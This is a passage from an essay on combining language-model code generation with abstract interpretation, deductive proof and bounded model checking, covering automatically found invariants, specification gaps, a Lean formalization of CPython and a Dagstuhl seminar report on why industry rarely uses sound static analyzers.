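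Abstract interpretation is still faster than deductive proof. A generation loop may produce dozens of drafts, most of them wrong. Writing hundreds of thousands of lines of proof for each would be wasteful, and a change to the program can invalidate much of an earlier proof. It makes more sense to run abstract interpretation on every draft and save the deductive proof for the last one.

The analyzer also finishes on unsafe programs and reports a set of suspicious states. A model trying to prove a false theorem may keep trying new arguments, and its failure doesn't show whether the theorem is false or just hard to prove. Running a bounded model checker alongside the proof attempt would help, since the checker may find a failing run.

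Deductive proofs also need invariants, and numerical domains find many of them automatically. In the tank program, the octagon analysis finds r + t = 10, which is the only difficult step in the proof. A model could probably generate this invariant too, but in a program with thousands of variables, a list of proven bounds greatly reduces the guesswork.

Neither method shows whether the requirement is right. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications and models becomes the difficult part. A 600,000-line proof that the steel controller never overshoots would not have revealed the stall. The same problem affects bug finding. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work, rarely trigger the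 failures that automated tools detect.

Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has no precise written definition, so in practice a program means whatever the standard interpreter does with it. Their agents have translated 16 percent of that interpreter into Lean and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which concern crashes or memory corruption that ordinary Python code can cause. Until such a project is complete, a proof about a Python controller relies on the translator's author having understood Python correctly, and Siboni and colleagues' translator showed how that can go wrong.

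### Why industry uses sound analyzers so little

In October 2025, a year before the library proofs, 36 researchers from universities and companies met at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre, to discuss sound static analysis. *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, the seminar report (Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues), describes such analysis as indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems but limited in its use elsewhere. Many companies rely on shallow checks of the program text, which are easy to run but miss serious errors.

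The participants voted on which open problems mattered most, and each could vote for several. Explaining an analyzer's results came first with 20 votes, followed by standard components for analyzing several languages (18), combining language models with static analysis (15) and using analysis earlier in development (13). New non-linear numerical domains received 7 votes. These are the preferences of people who build analyzers rather than of companies that decline to use them, but they suggest that the field needs other improvements more than it needs better mathematics.

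The group on explanation discussed an alarm that a sum a + b might overflow. An analyzer could trace the excessive ranges of a and b back to function inputs and to widening at a particular loop. A programmer could then add limits on the inputs, but the group wasn't sure what anyone could do with the widening information. This is less of a problem in a generation loop, because a model can try new widening thresholds or rewrite the program's loop.

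The group on earlier use wanted analyzers that quickly re-examine a program after a small change. It also suggested keeping results from several old versions in case an edit causes a large loss of precision, and warning programmers of such losses so they can write code that is easier to analyze. All of this would help with generated programs, since models revise them so often.

In a talk, Patrick Cousot listed problems that remain challenging, some after more than 50 years. They include soundness, scalability and widening, as well as missing specifications for libraries, a lack of education in static analysis, and the belief that artificial intelligence will solve everything. Language models have since made proofs much easier to produce and can draft specifications for libraries, but someone still has to check that the drafts match what the libraries do.

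Some of the necessary software already exists. Ferrara and colleagues describe Mopsa, an open-source analyzer for C, Python and programs that mix the two. They also describe Apron, a library that gives analyzers a common interface to relational domains. An obvious next experiment would be to run a relational analysis on the 174 steel controllers and count how many range warnings disappear.
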